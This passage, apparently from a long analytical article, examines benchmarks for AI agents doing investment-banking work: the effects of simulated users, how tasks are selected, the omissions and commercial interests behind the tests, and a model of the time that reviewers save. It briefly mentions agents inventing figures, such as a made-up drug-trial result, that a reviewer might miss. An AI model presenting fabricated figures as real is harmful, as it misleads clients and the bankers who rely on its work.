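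Some of the first difference is probably luck, because an agent can fail five runs in a row on a task it sometimes passes. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the second difference. The agent also did better with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%), which testing with a single simulated customer would not reveal.

*UserProxyBench* (2026) finds an even wider range with a newer agent, GPT-5.5, whose average score varied from 0.644 to 0.796 when only the simulated user changed. The simulated users' most common fault was giving away information too early. They did this 480 times, but it lowered the agent's pass rate by only about four points on average. In the 134 cases where the user strayed from its assigned goal, the pass rate dropped by more than 50 points.

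A fault can spoil a test even if it hardly changes the score. If the simulated manager in Bank-World's truck task volunteered the $6,000 payroll figure at the start, the agent could pass without showing that it would have asked for it. Simulated people can also be too easy to satisfy. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) warns that they may sound natural while approving broken work.

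Barres and colleagues tested for this kind of problem in CoworkerBench by running three agents on 30 tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3.1 or GPT-6.2 Astra playing the coworkers. They ran each combination three times, for 810 runs in total. No agent's pass rate changed significantly with the model playing the coworkers, and GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort came first with all three sets of coworkers. Coworkers' mistakes voided only three runs.

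CoworkerBench controls when coworkers act and fixes some of what they say, so it may well be less sensitive to the choice of model than τ-bench. But with 30 tasks and three runs of each, chance alone could move the difference between two pass rates by up to 15 points in either direction. The test could easily have missed a nine-point effect like the one Seshadri and colleagues found.

Replacing one language model with another also can't reveal habits that all language models share. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative and more alike than the people. They offered more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. An agent that does well with Marcus might therefore have a harder time with a human vice president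 who gives incomplete answers and then complains about the result.

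## How close are the tests to work in a real bank?

To build a test that represents a job, researchers need to know what people in it do, how often, and how long it takes. Lau and colleagues collected the most detailed evidence of this kind for investment banking. They surveyed 193 current and former bankers about junior work and 129 about where AI would be valuable, and interviewed eight for an hour each. Their tasks cover most of a junior banker's modeling and slide-making, but very little of the coordinating and following up that surrounds it.

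### From a survey to a set of tasks

The 193 bankers rated only the kinds of work they had done themselves. They said how often each came up, how long it took with revisions, and how badly an error could hurt the deal. They could also point out work missing from the list. Lau and colleagues then wrote a blueprint, which set how many tasks of each kind the benchmark should contain. They limited it to work that the other survey had identified as valuable and calculated each kind's share:

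Share of tasks = (frequency + duration) / (sum of frequency + duration over all kinds of work)

Frequency and duration are average ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The duration scale had eleven steps, from under 15 minutes to over a year, so a step near the top covers far more time than one near the bottom. If two kinds of work both rate 0.5 for frequency, but one rates 0.4 for duration and the other 0.6, the ratings add up to weights of 0.9 and 1.1. The longer kind gets 22% more tasks, although it may take up several times as many hours. This stops one kind of work from crowding out the rest, but the benchmark's average score therefore doesn't weight each kind of work by the hours bankers spend on it.

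The survey's list included process management and due diligence, but 94 of the benchmark's 100 tasks are modeling, valuation or client materials. Two are process management, and diligence has no category of its own. Process management includes keeping the deal calendar, tracking buyers' questions and getting answers from colleagues, which is hard to reproduce without simulated people. Debt capital markets, the group that helps companies issue bonds, is also underrepresented, with about 17% of the surveyed bankers but only 6% of the tasks. Every model did worst on those tasks, so matching the survey more closely would probably have lowered the scores.

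Almost three-quarters of the 193 participants had left investment banking. Lau and colleagues recruited some participants through Handshake's own network, whose members may not be typical bankers.

### How much of the week do the tasks cover?

Vidgen and colleagues asked 227 professionals on Mercor's marketplace how they spend their time. These are the averages for the 58 financial and investment analysts among them.

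| Activity | Share of working time |
|---|---|
| Core activities | 47.2% |
| Meetings | 14.7% |
| Communications | 13.5% |
| Administration | 10.4% |
| Learning | 8.3% |
| Non-productive time | 6.0% |

Financial modeling takes 23.5% of core time, or about 11% of all working time. Modeling, research, data analysis and presentations together take 62% of core time, so an agent that did all four perfectly and instantly would save analysts about 29% of their working time.

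The share is probably higher for a first-year analyst. The 227 professionals averaged 10.8 years' experience, and people who have worked that long usually build fewer models. The 129 bankers surveyed by Lau and colleagues, most of them analysts, said they spent over half of a typical week on deals and pitches. That figure probably includes many of the calls and emails that Vidgen and colleagues count separately.

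Barres and colleagues quote the economist Luis Garicano's remark that "the task is not the job", because a firm hires someone for a bundle of tasks. CoworkerBench tests more of that bundle than the banking benchmarks do. The professionals who worked its simulated days rated them 3.8 out of 5 for realism on average, but few of the days involved anything like a merger model.

### What the tests leave out

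Lau and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks lack live deal data, revision by a team, changing guidance and the support a bank gives its staff. The table shows whether each of the main omissions probably raises or lowers agents' scores. These are judgments, since nobody has measured the effects.

| Missing from most of the banking tests | Effect on scores | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Live, confidential deals | Raises them | Public data is tidier, and models may have seen it in training |
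| A senior's comments and a second draft | Lowers them | Graders treat the first draft as final |
| The bank's templates and past models | Lowers them | The agent has to design most workbooks itself |
| Relationships with clients | Raises them | The agent never has to win anyone's trust |
| Responsibility for errors | Raises them | An invented figure usually costs no more than a blank |

An associate at a bank would have noticed that GPT-5.4's Raytheon balance sheet didn't balance and sent it back with a comment. The agent might then have fixed it in minutes. But comments also include new instructions, and agents in Bank-World often failed to apply those to every document. A test that included a second draft would therefore favor some agents and reveal weaknesses in others.

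Templates could prevent some of agents' most damaging errors. *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026) describes a system for producing bank documents that stores each figure once, with its formula and sources. When the language model writes a slide, it inserts a reference to the stored figure instead of typing a number. In one example, the stored ratio of net debt to EBITDA is 2.99. The software rejects a sentence that gives the ratio as "about 3.0x" and a title stating that debt has fallen, because the ratio rose from 2.53. A bank with such a system would be much less likely to send out two slides with different revenue figures. However, the example doesn't measure how well the checks work.

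Real banks also have rules that nobody has written down. eFinancialCareers reports that developers at Goldman Sachs are running into this "tribal knowledge" as they start to use agents. To make a task fair, a benchmark maker has to put every necessary fact in the files or the request. An agent's first weeks in a bank could therefore go worse than its scores suggest, even with good templates.

### When makers keep the tasks that agents fail

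A task that every agent passes can't separate good agents from bad ones, so benchmark makers look for tasks that agents fail. For example, they might run an agent once on each of 1,000 candidate tasks and keep only the ones it fails. Selecting tasks this way lowers scores even though the agents haven't changed.

| | Easier tasks | Harder tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
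| Agent's chance of passing each | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| Failed on the first run, so kept | 25 | 275 | 300 |
| Kept tasks passed on a second run | 24 | 124 | 148 (49%) |

The agent passes 70% of the original tasks but 49% of the benchmark tasks. Another agent with the same overall ability but different weaknesses would have a smaller drop in its score, so the filter can also change how agents rank.

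*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) examines benchmarks that keep only the questions few models in a panel can solve. Li proves that when researchers score the same answers they used to choose the questions, a model never scores higher by being on the panel than it would if an outsider took its place. On the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, the penalty for being on the panel persisted when members answered in another prompt format. Filling half the panel with models from one line also put other models from that line at a small disadvantage.

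The experts who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks could revise them after seeing answers from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In January those three models passed between 18.3% and 18.4% of the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which the experts had not used, passed 24.0% and 23.0%. Gemini 3 Flash's lead of almost six points over the larger Gemini 3 Pro is surprising. The revisions may partly explain it, if they made the tasks harder for the three models the experts used. But Flash also used about eight times as many tokens as Pro, and GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5. The two GPT models tied on the banking tasks, which weakens the case that the revisions affected scores there.

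Choosing tasks because the models of late 2025 failed them can also exaggerate progress. Such tasks are unusually hard for those models, but less so for later ones that make different mistakes. This could explain some of the 44-point rise in APEX-Agents scores since January, but is unlikely to explain most of it.

CoworkerBench used a looser filter. An automatic screen for quality, variety and difficulty removed most of the generated tasks, and researchers chose 100 of the remaining 510. At least one of four models had to have failed each task, but that condition excludes little by itself. If four agents each had a 70% chance of passing a task and tried it once, at least one would fail 76% of the time. The earlier difficulty screen may have mattered more. Barres and colleagues warn that the selection may favor models other than those four, and the three top scorers (GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude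 Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon) were all outside that group. They are also among the newest models, so they might have led anyway.

Some test makers add difficulties deliberately. In *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), each simulated company has a list of planted contradictions, and the plan for each task specifies the traps it should contain. The best of nine models met 56.4% of the criteria. Real accounts also contain contradictions, but probably not as regularly.

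BankerToolBench's tasks are probably the most typical of real work, because Lau and colleagues chose them from the blueprint and don't report dropping any that agents found easy. But its bankers looked at an agent's output before writing each rubric, which may have drawn their attention to that agent's mistakes. A bank can't infer from pass rates on the other benchmarks what share of its ordinary requests an agent could handle. It could estimate that share by testing the agent on a random sample of requests from its own email.

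### What would a high score mean?

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares APEX-Agents with two tests of other professional work. The report, written for the research group Epoch AI, dates from February, so its scores are old.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | OpenAI | Mercor |
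| Work | Design, video and other visual projects | 44 occupations | Banking, consulting and law |
| Origin of the tasks | Past freelance projects | Written by experts | Written by experts, made harder for models |
| Average human hours | 29 | 7 | About 2 |
| Files supplied | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant ones |
| Grading | Experts compare with a person's work | Experts compare with a person's work | A model judge applies a rubric |
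| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

Agents scored far higher on GDPval than on APEX-Agents, even though GDPval's tasks take people more than three times as long, so human hours don't explain the order of the scores. One reason for the gap is that GDPval compares an agent's work with a person's, while APEX-Agents fails a task for one missed criterion. GDPval's 74% is the share of comparisons in which experts preferred the agent's work (60%) or called a tie (14%), so an agent's file can be imperfect and still win. The irrelevant files and the selection of hard tasks in APEX-Agents probably widened the gap.

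The agents' software also lowered some scores. Freelancers on the Remote Labor Index could use Photoshop, which didn't run on the agents' Linux desktop. Brand and Burnham suspect a milder problem in APEX-Agents, where many of the tools only wrap Python libraries that the models could have used directly.

All three tests give the agent one fixed request and grade one set of outputs. Brand and Burnham therefore argue that even near-perfect scores wouldn't mean that agents could replace a whole profession. They expect a change like the one in programming, where people now spend less time writing code and more time delegating and checking it. This seems right for banking too, because much of an analyst's week falls outside the tested tasks. The change would still be large, because the tasks include the work analysts stay late to do.

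### Who gains from the scores?

Several of the tests' makers have a commercial interest in the results. Handshake AI and Mercor sell expert-written data to AI developers. Low scores help them argue that models need more training data, and later gains help them argue that the data works. Researchers at Rogo and Julius, which sell AI software for finance work, have also built benchmarks. Both companies have a reason to prefer tests that resemble what their products do well.

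Lau and colleagues report that their bankers found APEX-Agents and GDPval were too simple and left out essential junior work. Handshake and Mercor are rivals, so this review isn't neutral, but APEX-Agents does have few banking tasks that require a file.

Lau and colleagues disclose that they work for Handshake AI and declare no other competing interests. They also published their tasks, rubrics and code, which is a more useful safeguard because skeptics can rerun the test. Mercor did the same for APEX-Agents and CoworkerBench, and people independent of the researchers reviewed the CoworkerBench tasks. Mercor is less open about APEX-Accounting, which it built with Ramp, a finance-software company. It keeps all 160 scored tasks private and has published only ten practice tasks. Benchek and colleagues do report a result unfavorable to Ramp, since scores rose by an average of only 1.2 points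 with a harness modeled on Ramp's.

Choices that look reasonable one at a time, such as which tasks to keep and where to set the pass mark, are a bigger risk than falsified scores. None of this suggests that anyone did falsify them.

### What do banks report?

Most of the public evidence from banks comes from executives. In *Wall Street's AI strategy could destroy its leadership pipeline* (Adams, 2026), an unnamed investment-bank chief executive says that Claude and Rogo can do most of an analyst's tasks faster and more accurately, but the article gives no error rates or hours. In 2025 Goldman Sachs' chief executive, David Solomon, said AI could do 95% of the work on a share-listing prospectus in minutes, a job that used to take six people two weeks, and that "the last 5% now matters" (Maidan, *AI could wipe out entire Wall Street teams*). His claim is compatible with very low benchmark scores,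 because a prospectus that is 95% right would fail any test that requires all of it to be right.

*AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs* (Crosman, 2026) reports hiring freezes in some areas as banks deploy more AI. But *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the agents work mainly in trading, treasury and wealth management, with advisory work still to come. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises skepticism about adoption claims in general, because banks have no clear definition of agentic AI and no good way to measure the return on it.

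Bankers who had used AI tools were less impressed than the executives. The 129 respondents to Lau and colleagues' survey rated ten tools 3.12 out of 5 on average, and only 10% thought current tools met their needs. The most common complaint was too many errors (78%), followed by heavy manual review and output too unreliable for clients (66% each). Only 12% complained about cost. The survey predates April 2026, so its tools are older than the OpenAI product that Lucy (2026) reported on in September in *OpenAI launches financial tool for Wall Street bankers*. That product connects deal data from companies such as PitchBook to GPT-6 Astra.

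The best recent field evidence comes from outside banking. Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026), in *KOLAB*, recorded 50 professionals from 40 occupations as they used Claude, and sometimes other AI tools, on problems from their own jobs. Of the 692 outputs that annotators labeled, the professionals used 65.9% unchanged, modified 19.1% and rejected 15.0%.

KOLAB is good evidence that professionals keep most of what an agent gives them when they delegate in small steps. In BankerToolBench, by contrast, bankers would have sent none of the files without changes. Most of the outputs in KOLAB, though, were pieces of a project, such as a floor plan or a music track, and the person who asked for each piece could steer the agent toward it. The study is also weaker evidence that the professionals were right to keep the work, because people can adopt work without noticing its mistakes.

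### When a person checks the work

A low pass rate for unsupervised work doesn't settle whether an agent saves time under supervision. Suppose a banker needs H hours to do a task alone and R hours to review an agent's draft. With probability p the draft is worth repairing, which takes F hours, and otherwise the banker starts again. Then:

Expected hours = R + p × F + (1 − p) × H

The agent saves time if p is greater than R / (H − F). BankerToolBench tasks take bankers five hours on average, and bankers said they would have built on 69% of the files produced by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The review and repair times in the table are assumptions.

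| Share worth repairing | Hours to review | Hours to repair | Expected hours, compared with 5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 0.5 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 69% | 1 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| 69% | 2 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| 16% | 1 | 1.5 | 5.4 |

The last row uses GPT-5.4's pass rate instead of the share of drafts worth repairing, which wrongly makes a helpful agent look like a waste of time. The third row shows that even useful drafts can take more time than they save if they are slow to check. Review time is therefore the most important number here, and none of the banking benchmarks measures it. The choice of model also matters. Graders for Kensho's *FrontierFinance* judged twice as many workbooks worth repairing from GPT-5.4 as from Opus 4.6.

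*One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) compares financial models built by 24 agents with how professionals build them. Every agent did better on mechanical items than on items requiring judgment, with a median gap of 26 points, so reviewers can save time by concentrating on the assumptions. The best agent scored 53.4, while the lowest of twelve senior analysts scored 83.8, so a senior reviewer could still add a lot to the work of the agents available in July.

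The formula assumes that the reviewer finds every error. A banker who saves an hour but misses an invented drug-trial result may lose a client. Bankers learn to spot such errors partly by building financial models themselves. According to eFinancialCareers, Goldman partner Chris Churchman worries that they will lose that skill if they spend their time tuning AI systems and relying on the output.
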